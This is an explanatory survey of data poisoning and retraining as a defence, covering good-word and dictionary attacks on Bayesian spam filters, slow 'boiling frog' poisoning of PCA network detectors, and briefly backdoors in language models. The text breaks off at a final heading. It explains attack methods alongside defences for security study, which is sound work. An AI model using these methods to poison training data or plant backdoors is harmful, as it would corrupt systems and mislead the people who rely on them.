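# Frequent retraining as a defence against poisoned training data, from spam filters to periodically refitted AI models

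## Poisoned training data, evasion and the ways a model is retrained

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the next model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Retraining, or refitting, means fitting a deployed model again on newer data. Operators retrain because mail, language and user behaviour change over time, but writers on spam filtering have also recommended it for about twenty years as a defence against poisoning. The recommendation seems odd at first, because new training data can also contain new poison.

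The best-known form of the claim that retraining defends against poisoned data comes from a short review of spam research, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). It covers published attacks on Bayesian spam filters, which score a message by the words in it. Discussing a 2005 paper by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, Graham-Cumming wrote that retraining was "effective at preventing all the attack types", and that this held "even when the retraining data had been poisoned". He advised operators to retrain regularly and to deny spammers any feedback. Wikipedia's article on Bayesian poisoning repeats the quoted sentence word for word, in a passage that follows the review almost line by line, but does not describe the experiment behind it.

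The experiment does not fully support the 2006 sentence. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek retrained a filter under simulated evasion by adding correctly labelled attack messages to its training set, and they called the results preliminary. They tried retraining only against attackers who could send test messages to the filter, so "all the attack types" is too broad. The word "poisoned" is a bigger problem. In the spam literature of the time, it covered almost any addition of extra words to spam, whether to get that one message delivered or to spoil the filter for later mail. Researchers now use the word only for attacks on training, so a reader today would take the sentence to mean far more than anyone had tested.

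### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The most popular spam filter of the period was naive Bayes. During training it counts how often each word occurs in spam and how often in ham, the trade's name for legitimate mail. From the two frequencies it computes a weight for the word:

weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legit) ]

A word more common in spam has a positive weight, and a word more common in ham a negative one. To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of its words, together with a prior term for how much of all mail is spam:

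score = log [ P(spam) / P(legit) ] + sum of the word weights

If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter marks the message as spam. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class, which allows the simple addition.

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a message so that the filter lets it through. As an example with invented numbers, suppose spam and ham are equally common, so that the prior term is zero, and set the threshold at zero too. Let "viagra" occur in 5% of spam and 0.05% of ham. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm, the word's weight, is about 4.6. A message in which "viagra" is the only word that affects the score therefore scores 4.6 and goes to the spam folder. Now let "meeting", "agenda" and "Thursday" each occur in 1% of spam and 10% of ham, which gives each a weight of about −2.3.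 Adding all three to the message lowers its score to about −2.3, and the filter lets it through.

A false positive is legitimate mail, or ham, that the filter labels as spam, and a false negative is spam that it labels as ham. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, so an operator can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For most people, losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving an unwanted advertisement, so the two errors suit different attacks. A spammer wants false negatives, while someone who wants the victim to miss a rival's bid or stop using the filter wants false positives.

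### Evasion, poisoning and two kinds of contamination

The spammer in the example above used evasion, which means altering an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. Poisoning changes the model itself. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. The two can overlap when the operator retrains the filter, because earlier evasive messages still in the mailbox may be used as training data.

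The effect of retraining depends on what the filter learns from those messages. Suppose users report the padded spam and the operator retrains on it. "Meeting", "agenda" and "Thursday" now occur in, say, 10% of spam, as often as in ham. Their weights go to zero, so the padding has no effect and the spammer's message scores 4.6 again. The new training set is contaminated, because the attacker wrote part of it, but those examples were correctly labelled and the filter learned something true about current mail from them. Machine-learning engineers now do this deliberately in adversarial training, where they generate attack inputs and train the model on them with their correct labels. NIST counts this among the few defences against evasion that have held up, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

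If the attacker sends so much padded spam that the three words occur in 40% of the spam, each word has a weight of about +1.4. A genuine note about Thursday's meeting and its agenda then starts at 4.2, well above the threshold, and the filter blocks it unless other words lower the score enough. Every label in the training set is correct, but the filter has wrongly learned that the owner's ordinary office correspondence looks like spam.

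Graham-Cumming's review describes a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, extended this idea to a "dictionary attack", which uses spam containing a whole dictionary of words.

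Contaminated training data can therefore do harm even when its labels are correct. An attacker who controls the labels has an easier job and can flip them, entering spam as ham. One who doesn't can still use what NIST calls clean-label poisoning. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software supplies the label. It matters whether attack examples correct the model's errors or give it new ones. Lowd and Meek tested examples that correct errors.

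An attacker can contaminate a spam filter's training data without breaking into any system. Nelson and colleagues, who named this the contamination assumption, considered different ways of retraining. If the operator retrains on all mail, the attacker's mail is included. If people label a training set by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam and include them. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, since the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

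### What a retrained model carries forward

"Retraining" covers several procedures, which differ in how much they keep from earlier training. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes incremental updating, in which each new example adjusts the existing classifier, from periodic retraining, in which incoming data is stored in a buffer and a new classifier is fitted at fixed intervals or when performance drops. For poisoning, it helps to classify the procedures slightly differently, by what happens to the old weights and the old data.

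An operator can discard the weights and train from scratch on the whole archive. This removes everything the old weights had learned, but the new model trains on every archived example with its label, including old poison. New attack examples make up only a small part of such a large set, which can help or hurt.

Training from scratch on only recent data, such as the last six months, removes older poisoned examples along with the other old data. If the attacker stops sending poisoned examples, the training set will eventually contain none. However, the training set is also smaller, so the same number of new poisoned examples makes up a larger fraction of it.

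The remaining option is continued training, which trains the old weights further on new data. The operator may delete every poisoned example from the archive and still keep the effect of the poison, because the old weights were trained on those examples. A related problem arises when the weights come from someone else. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, describes a fine-tuning arrangement in which the user downloads a pretrained model from an untrusted source and trains only the final classification layer, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

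Discarding a model's weights does not correct labels that were wrong when people entered them. Lowd and Meek accepted a 10% false positive rate in their tests partly because the Hotmail volunteers who labelled the mail made mistakes, some of them possibly malicious.

Sometimes a model produces its own training labels. Graham-Cumming ran a spam filter in "train-on-everything" mode, in which it classified each message and then trained on that classification. He sent it messages with a real spam header and a single random eight-letter word as the body. The filter correctly marked each one as spam and added the nonsense word to its database, which slightly lowered the estimated probability of every genuine spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, a hundred for each real spam in the test, the share of spam caught had fallen from 99.80% to under 97%. Graham-Cumming thought the attack was impractical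 because it took so many messages, and easy to stop by purging rare words or switching the mode off. But if an operator stores the filter's classifications as labels, a later refit from scratch will train on them too.

### Language models and backdoors

Developers of language models face the same choices at far greater expense. They start with random weights and pretrain the model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model is generally not yet suited to practical use, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents this sequence for its open models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1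 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text, and then post-trained. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, so outputs of earlier models can pass into new ones on a very large scale.

A trained model has no information about later events, and pretraining again from scratch costs too much to do often. One remedy is continued pretraining on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* on six open models, using web crawls from after each model's cutoff date. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in those crawls were new; earlier crawls had already covered the rest. Five of the six models improved on questions about events before their cutoff, which the researchers attribute mainly to this replay of old material. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a deliberate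 form of replay, in which developers mix a small buffer of the original training data into the new text. Both kinds of replay protect old knowledge, but they could also reintroduce an old poisoned page.

Outsiders write much of the training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists web pages that its crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Retraining intervals are also longer than in spam filtering, where Nelson and colleagues assume roughly weekly retraining. Claude Sonnet 5 came out five months after its training cutoff and Gemini 3.1 Pro thirteen months after, according to the dates collected in Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* (2026).

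Much of the worry about poisoned language models concerns backdoors, which are behaviours planted by poisoning that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. When a good word attack gets spam into the inbox, users complain, and their complaints become the correct labels for the next refit. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet produces no errors to report, so the next refit has no such labels to use.

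### Three positions on retraining

One position, based on Lowd and Meek's results, is that retraining works even on contaminated data, because the model can learn what to catch from the attacker's own messages once they are correctly labelled. Nelson and colleagues' work leads to the opposite view, that retraining lets the poison in, because every refit gives the attacker another chance to write part of the training set. An intermediate position is that retraining works within limits, which its supporters try to specify. For example, ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* fixes the fraction of incoming data that an attacker may poison while the model is still learning.

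## The case that retraining works even on contaminated data

The claim that retraining works on contaminated data rests mainly on one experiment by Lowd and Meek, using mail from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. The mail came from Hotmail's feedback loop, in which volunteers labelled some of their own messages as spam or legitimate. *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) describes the loop as it ran a year later, when Microsoft polled over 100,000 volunteers daily, sending each an extra copy of one of their own messages to label.

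Lowd and Meek trained on 500,000 labelled messages from before May 1, 2004, and tested on 10,000 that arrived between May 1 and May 8. The test messages came from a different set of users. Each volunteer had labelled only a few messages, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users instead of one for each.

They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy (maxent) filter, a form of logistic regression. Both add up word weights, but maxent chooses all its weights together to make the training labels as probable as possible. Maxent was more accurate and missed 31% less spam at the same false positive rate. It also gave some words much larger negative weights, which a spammer can exploit by adding those words to a message. On a scale where added words with a total weight of −1 get half of the blocked spam through, the most negative word weight was −0.63 for maxent and −0.13 for naive Bayes.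 At those weights, a spammer would need two words to get a typical blocked spam past maxent and eight to get it past naive Bayes.

### How spammers could find good words

In what Lowd and Meek call a passive attack, the spammer has to guess which words will make a message look legitimate, without feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a sign of it. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The best passive method was to pick words that were much more frequent in ordinary text than in a public archive of spam. To get half of the blocked spam through, this method needed 112 words against naive Bayes, using Reuters news articles as the ordinary text, and 149 against maxent, using Usenet posts.

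In an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can send test messages to it. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the accepted message a word at a time until the filter blocks it. That message is now so close to the threshold that a single good word will usually get it through again. In the First-N attack, the spammer adds dictionary words to this message one by one and keeps the first words that get it through. In the Best-N attack, the spammer also adds a spammy word to the borderline message and checks which good words can outweigh it. Repeating this with other spammy words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

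The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, the number of test messages needed to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million spams delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

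They also considered other defences, but found only frequent retraining effective. An operator could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in paragraphs copied from the web. Making the filter's answers slightly random causes it to make more mistakes, and the spammer can still send more tests and average the results.

### The retraining experiment

Lowd and Meek split the 10,000 test messages at random into 5,000 for retraining and 5,000 for retesting. They padded the spam in the retraining half with random words from a list of 1,000 good words, which came from one of the active attacks, and left the legitimate messages unchanged. They added one word at a time and stopped as soon as the message got past the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they used the original message. Stopping early made the test harder for the defence, because the filter had fewer of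 the attacker's words to learn from.

They added this half, with the padded spam still labelled as spam, to the original 500,000 messages and retrained. Because these 5,000 messages were only about 1% of the total, they duplicated the messages to increase their weight. They tried from one to 100 copies and chose the number that gave the best results on padded and ordinary test mail together. They then measured how much spam in the retesting half each filter blocked before and after retraining. They did this for both filters and for both First-N and Best-N lists.

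The table shows the percentage drop in blocked spam, relative to the original filter on ordinary mail. A minus sign means the filter blocked more spam than before.

| Filter and word list | Padded spam, before retraining | Padded spam, after retraining | Ordinary spam, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.52% | −0.02% | −0.02% |
| Maxent, First-N | 99.76% | −0.30% | −0.60% |
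| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.22% | −1.38% | −1.38% |
| Maxent, Best-N | 99.94% | 0.15% | −0.90% |

Before retraining, the attacks got 62.52% to 99.94% of the previously blocked spam past the filters. After retraining, both naive Bayes and maxent blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. Maxent recovered as well as naive Bayes even though it had been almost useless against padded spam. The slight improvements over the baseline probably mean little, given the labelling errors in the test mail.

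Retraining a naive Bayes filter on padded spam can turn the padding into evidence of spam. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of ham and 0.1% of spam. Its weight is log(0.001/0.02), or about −3.0, so a spammer who adds ten such words lowers a message's spam score by about 30. If the operator retrains after each of these words has come to appear in 4% of spam, the weight becomes log(0.04/0.02), or about +0.7. The same ten words then raise the score by about 7, so the spammer would do better to leave them out.

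The example also shows why the copies matter. If half of all messages are spam and each padded spam contains 80 of the 1,000 words on the list, each word occurs in 8% of the padded spam. Adding the 2,500 padded spams once to an archive with 250,000 older ones raises the word's frequency in spam only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. Its weight is then −2.4, which is still very useful to the spammer. With 100 copies of each new message, the frequency reaches 4%. Lowd and Meek report that retraining was especially effective with duplication, although they don't say how many copies they settled on.

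### Why using an attack can defeat it

The argument behind these results is that spammers can't profit from a trick without using it. A spammer makes no money from a list of good words until messages containing them reach people's inboxes, where recipients can report them. Each report gives the operator another correctly labelled example of the trick. The better a list works and the more widely the spammer uses it, the more examples the operator collects. The operator doesn't need to understand the attack, because retraining updates the word counts automatically. A list that took 62,000 test messages to compile loses its value at the next refit, and the spammer has to compile a new one.

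Early experience with Bayesian filters was also encouraging. In *So Far, So Good*, written a year after his essay *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2003) reported that spammers were trying to add good words but that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, though he was describing his own filter and not a controlled test. He had argued earlier, in a remark Graham-Cumming quotes, that the best good words are personal, such as friends' names or terms from someone's work, and that spammers can't discover them. Lowd and Meek's shared filter lacked this protection, since a word that was good for one user was good for all of them, which makes its recovery more impressive.

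The argument assumes that the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they "assume (and hope!)" is true.

### What Lowd and Meek did not test

Lowd and Meek described their preliminary study as "one plausible scenario". Several of their choices made the defender's job easier than it would be in practice.

The most important limitation is that the attacker never responded. The spam in the retesting half contained words from the same 1,000-word list as the spam in the retraining half, and both halves came from the same eight days of mail. Nobody sent test messages to the retrained filter to find a new list, or retrained it a second time. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can learn to ignore a word list it has trained on, but not evidence of how it would do against the next one.

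The simulated attacker also wanted only to get spam delivered. Lowd and Meek changed only spam, kept its correct label and added no more words than each message needed to get past the filter, so they did not test flipped labels or Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack.

Another limitation is that Lowd and Meek compared filters at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. If retraining on padded spam made some legitimate mail look more like spam, they could raise the threshold to keep the rate at 10%, and the damage would show up only as missed spam. The retrained filters missed no more spam than before, so the damage at that setting must have been small. But 10% is very lenient, since operators run most spam filters at a very low false positive rate, as Yih and colleagues point out. Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5% and found the filters more vulnerable to good word attacks, but they give no retraining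 results for that setting.

They also chose the number of copies by looking at results on both padded and ordinary test data. An operator can't do this, because the mail that the retrained filter will have to classify hasn't arrived yet. The reported recovery is therefore closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect.

Duplication also has side effects, which Yih and colleagues show with a small example. In ten good messages, one word never occurs and another occurs once. Naive Bayes filters commonly add one to each count so that no probability is zero. This makes the counts 1 and 2, so the second word is twice as strong a sign of good mail as the first. If the operator copies every message ten times, the counts become 1 and 11, and the second word is eleven times as strong. Yih and colleagues deliberately did this to good mail and caught more spam at the same low false positive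 rate. Copying spam can likewise turn a word from a single attack message into strong evidence of spam. If a volunteer has mislabelled one of the new messages, the operator copies that mistake too.

### Mistakes in the Hotmail labels

The training labels already contained ordinary user errors, which made the test harder in one respect than it looks. Yih and colleagues estimated that very roughly 3% of labels in the Hotmail feedback loop were wrong. At that rate, about 15,000 of Lowd and Meek's 500,000 training messages had the wrong label, three times the number of messages they added for retraining. Some volunteers marked viruses or phishing messages as good. Others received identical messages but disagreed about whether they were spam, and nobody could say who was right. Retraining worked despite these errors and disagreements, so it doesn't require perfect labels.

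Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that label errors can harm or even break some of the best spam filters of the time. Their modified filters worked well when the errors were uniformly random, but much less well with the mistakes that real users made. This may be because people tend to be wrong about the same kinds of message, so their errors reinforce each other instead of averaging out. Deliberate mislabelling would presumably be at least as concentrated on particular kinds of message.

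Hotmail's error rate may also be lower than many operators can expect. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) cite error rates of 3% to 7% when people are explicitly asked to classify messages. They suggest the rate may be higher still when a provider has only a "report spam" button and assumes every unreported message is ham. This matters for the argument that attackers give themselves away, because a padded spam message that nobody reports would then enter the training set as ham.

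### Later experiments on retraining with attack examples

Other researchers soon confirmed that retraining on padded spam helps. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones, and disguised spam by combining it with parts of legitimate messages. According to a summary by Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, the disguise reduced the accuracy of four filters from as much as 98% to between 50% and 75%. Accuracy on the disguised messages improved when the researchers labelled them all as spam and trained the filters on an equal mix of normal and disguised mail.

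Jorgensen and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which was closer to real use because it kept the mail in chronological order. They divided 36,674 messages into eleven consecutive batches, trained on each batch and tested on the next. They added good words to half of the spam in the test batches. With 500 added words, naive Bayes caught only 50.0% of the spam, down from 98.4%, which suggests that almost all the padded messages got through. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, another common type of classifier, did only slightly better.

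They then padded half of the training spam as well. Adding just ten good words per message raised the share of spam these three filters caught under the 500-word attack by around 30%. With 30 words per message, padding a test message began to make it more likely to go to the spam folder, as in the worked example above.

In a more extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew exactly which good words the filter used and added all of them to every spam message. The three ordinary filters caught less than 6% of this spam. When the researchers added the same words to the training spam, every filter they tested except naive Bayes recovered completely.

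They warned that these results depend on the spammer using the same good words in the training and test mail, which nobody can guarantee in practice. They preferred a method that needs no attack examples. It separates a message's words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups and marks the message as spam if any one group looks like spam, so good words can't cancel out bad ones. Without any padded spam in its training data, this filter's catch rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.7% under the 500-word attack. Retraining is therefore not the only defence against good words, although it was the only effective one that Lowd and Meek had found.

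Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) present the most general version of the approach in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They removed one of the main weaknesses of the 2005 experiment by letting the simulated attacker respond to every new filter. Their method, RAD, first trains a classifier on the original data. For each malicious example, a program then looks for the change that best evades this classifier with a reasonable amount of effort from the attacker. RAD adds the altered examples to the training set, labelled as malicious, and retrains the classifier. It repeats these steps until the program finds no new examples to add, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments.

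They also proved a guarantee about the result. Define a classifier's adversarial risk as its total error when benign examples stay as they are and each malicious example is changed in the way that best evades that classifier, plus the usual penalty for large weights. If RAD stops because it has nothing left to add, then

lowest possible adversarial risk ≤ training error in the last round

where the training error includes the same penalty. The reason is simple. When RAD stops, the attacker's best change to every malicious example is already in the training set. The training error therefore includes everything that counts towards the final classifier's adversarial risk, as well as errors on the original malicious examples and earlier altered versions. Reducing the training error puts a ceiling on the damage that evasion can do, at least on the training data.

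The guarantee fails if real attackers find better changes than the program did. It also fails if the operator removes or reweights the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and benign data.

Li and colleagues tested RAD on Enron email and images of handwritten digits, using logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. The ordinary versions did badly when the attacker could make changes easily, but the retrained ones kept high accuracy almost regardless of how hard changes were to make. On data without any attack, retraining never made a classifier significantly worse and sometimes improved it. They also tested filters on messages from an earlier study in which people had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. A filter retrained on simulated human evasion caught more of these real attempts than an ordinary one.

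RAD is strong evidence that a classifier can learn from attack examples when their labels are correct. However, the defender generates those examples, so RAD doesn't test what happens when outsiders can write part of the training set. In a later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) explicitly leave poisoning out of scope.

Li and Vorobeychik are also sceptical of the kind of retraining that spam filter operators actually do. They think neither periodic retraining on new data nor a single round of retraining on artificial attack examples gives much protection. They call repeated retraining "a weak solution" because attackers adapt quickly and labelling new data is expensive. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered fully after one round, but their attacker kept using the old word list, while Li and Vorobeychik expect an attacker to study the new filter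 and change tactics.

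## The case that retraining lets the poison in

An attacker can also try to influence a filter's retraining. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attackers usually can't access an existing training database, but they can often supply new data for it, for example by attacking honeypots, the decoy systems that malware researchers use to collect samples. Poison supplied this way can affect a model only if its operator retrains it.

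A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this argument. In *Can machine learning be secure?* (2006) they asked whether an attacker could make a learning system reject valid email, or perform so badly that its administrators would have to turn it off. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote that the ability to adapt, usually the main reason for using machine learning in security, is also a vulnerability.

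### How correctly labelled spam does damage

In the earlier example, training on padded spam stopped the words "meeting" and "agenda" from helping the spammer, but with enough of that spam, the filter also classified a genuine note about a meeting as spam. Retraining to counter the good word attack can therefore cause false positives.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, poisoned a Bayesian spam filter with three messages. POPFile counts every repetition of a word, so a word that is only slightly typical of legitimate email can outweigh everything else in a message if it occurs often enough. The researchers started with a real email whose sender said thanks, promised to look at something next week and wished the reader a nice weekend. POPFile was almost certain that it was legitimate. They then sent three spam messages padded with "thanks",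 "next" and "end", each repeated 1,000 times, and POPFile let all three through. When they marked the messages as spam, as POPFile encourages users to do, the filter began to classify the friendly email as spam.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming had chosen the three words to match that email. POPFile could block the trick by limiting how often it counts a word in one message. They also warned that with 10,000 repetitions, marking the friendly email as ham again might not repair the filter. That correction would add each word to the ham counts only once or twice, against thousands of occurrences in spam.

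### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation trains it on everyone's mail and retrains it periodically, such as weekly. Their attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the organisation always labels the attack messages correctly as spam.

SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word and ignores repetitions. Apart from an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, it scores each word as follows:

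score(word) = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing the word + share of ham containing the word)

A score near 0 suggests ham and a score near 1 suggests spam. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words and labels the message as ham, spam or "unsure".

Nelson and colleagues worked out the best attack from two properties of this method. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the overall score of a message that contains it. The attacker therefore loses nothing by adding more words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word. In practice, a dictionary approximates this.

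A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few messages are enough. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "agenda" occurs in 50 of the ham messages and 5 of the spam. The word's score is 0.09, which strongly suggests ham. After the operator trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. Scores for rarer words change more. If a word occurs in five ham messages and no spam, its score rises from 0 to 0.95. The same 101 messages can raise the score of every word in the dictionary.

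Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on the mail of the energy company Enron with spam added. One version used 98,568 words from a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions and worked better, because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack emails using the Usenet words were added to about 10,000 others, making up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The attack hardly affected how the filter classified spam, but Nelson and colleagues expected most users to stop using a filter this bad and so see all their spam.

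The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each message was enormous. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the spelling-dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. At 1%, the attacker would still have written roughly three-quarters of the words in the training set. SpamBayes ignores repeats of a word within a message, so this volume doesn't explain the damage, but it would make the attack easy to notice. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that shorter messages would probably be harder to detect. They said an attacker could adapt to checks on message size but did not test this.

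Lowd and Meek's spammer only wanted to deliver advertisements, so had no reason to add 90,000 words to a message. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Retraining on correctly labelled attack messages is safe only if the attacker isn't trying to cause false positives.

### An attack on one expected email

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. In their example, a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, so it sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. After training on this spam, the filter treats those names as signs of spam and may hide the real bid. Because the attacker needs only words that are likely to be in the bid, the messages can be much shorter than a dictionary.

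The researchers started with a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. In one test they added 300 attack messages, which they describe as 16% of the original training mail, although 300 is 6% of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. In another test, an attacker who guessed half the words and sent 100 messages got 32% of the targets misclassified. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

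Partial guesses work because the words that the attacker guesses correctly become much more spam-like, while the target's other words become only slightly less so. Those other words become less spam-like because the attack adds spam messages that don't contain them.

The focused attack is also harder to notice than the dictionary attack. Users soon complain about a filter that loses a third of all legitimate mail, but a customer who never receives a bid may not know it is missing, and so won't correct the filter before the next refit.

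### Screening messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), estimates how much harm a message would do before the filter trains on it. RONI draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50. It trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their errors on the validation set. It repeats this with five different samples and rejects the message if the average harm is large. Because the training sets are small, the effect of a single message is easy to measure.

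RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A simple cut-off could therefore separate the two groups, though the test was small and none of the attackers tried to stay below the cut-off.

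RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. It measures harm only on mail the operator already has, and a focused attack harms an email that hasn't arrived yet. On the SpamBayes mailing list, one subscriber suggested adopting RONI against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

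The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the data, scored the other half and used those scores to set new thresholds. The filter then never labelled ham as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker had sent only 1% of the mail. Users would have to look through that spam to find the ham marked unsure, much as they would without a filter.

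### Filters that label their own training data

The SpamBayes attacks work even though people label the training data correctly. If a filter trains on its own classifications, the attacker doesn't need anyone to label the messages. Graham-Cumming got 101 additional spam messages past such a filter by sending it one-word messages, but each additional spam message delivered took nearly 3,400 of them.

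The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only for lost legitimate messages would have seen an improvement. Graham-Cumming noted that the attack would need fewer messages against filters that calculate probabilities from the total number of words, because each message could contain many random words.

### Slow poisoning of a network detector

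Anomaly detectors often train on unlabelled data. They learn what normal activity looks like from recent data and raise an alarm when new activity is too different. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) poisoned such a detector, which monitors traffic between the main hubs of a computer network. The attacker controls one hub and wants to flood a target with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off the alarm.

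The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across all the network's links. It treats the four strongest patterns as normal and measures how much of the new traffic they leave unexplained. In geometric terms, the patterns are directions that together span a "normal" space. If a flood adds traffic of size *a* along one route, the unexplained part is approximately

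*a* × sin θ

where θ is the angle between that route's direction and the normal space. At an angle of 80 degrees, nearly all of the flood is unexplained. If the attacker can reduce the angle to 30 degrees, only half of it is.

To reduce the angle, the attacker sends widely varying amounts of junk traffic along the route in advance. PCA fits its normal directions to the variation in traffic, so after retraining, one of them points closer to the attacker's route. The most effective method added most of the junk when the link was already busy.

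Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. The miss rate doubled after a week of junk that increased traffic on the attacked route by an average of 4%, and rose to 24% when the increase was 10%. They then tried a "boiling frog" attack, which increases the poisoning gradually over several weeks. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% from week to week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

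The slow attack works because each retraining makes the previous week's poison part of what counts as normal. Suppose a much simpler detector raises an alarm when traffic is more than 10% above last week's average. A sudden 40% increase sets it off, but an attacker who raises traffic by 5% each week never does, and by the seventh week traffic is 41% above its original level. A detector still using the original average would raise an alarm in the second week. Frequent retraining also speeds up the attack in this example, because if the operator retrained every day, the attacker could make the same seven steps in a week.

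A later paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that boiling frog attacks need much less junk traffic than short attacks and take only moderately longer. PCA is especially easy to mislead because a few extreme values can greatly change its directions. Using more than four patterns did not help. In *Antidote* (2009), the Berkeley group and colleagues developed a detector that is less sensitive to extreme values. Other detectors are vulnerable to slow poisoning too. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues used small steps to defeat the anomaly detection that protects network coordinate systems, which estimate delays between computers.

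### Industrial detectors that resisted, then failed

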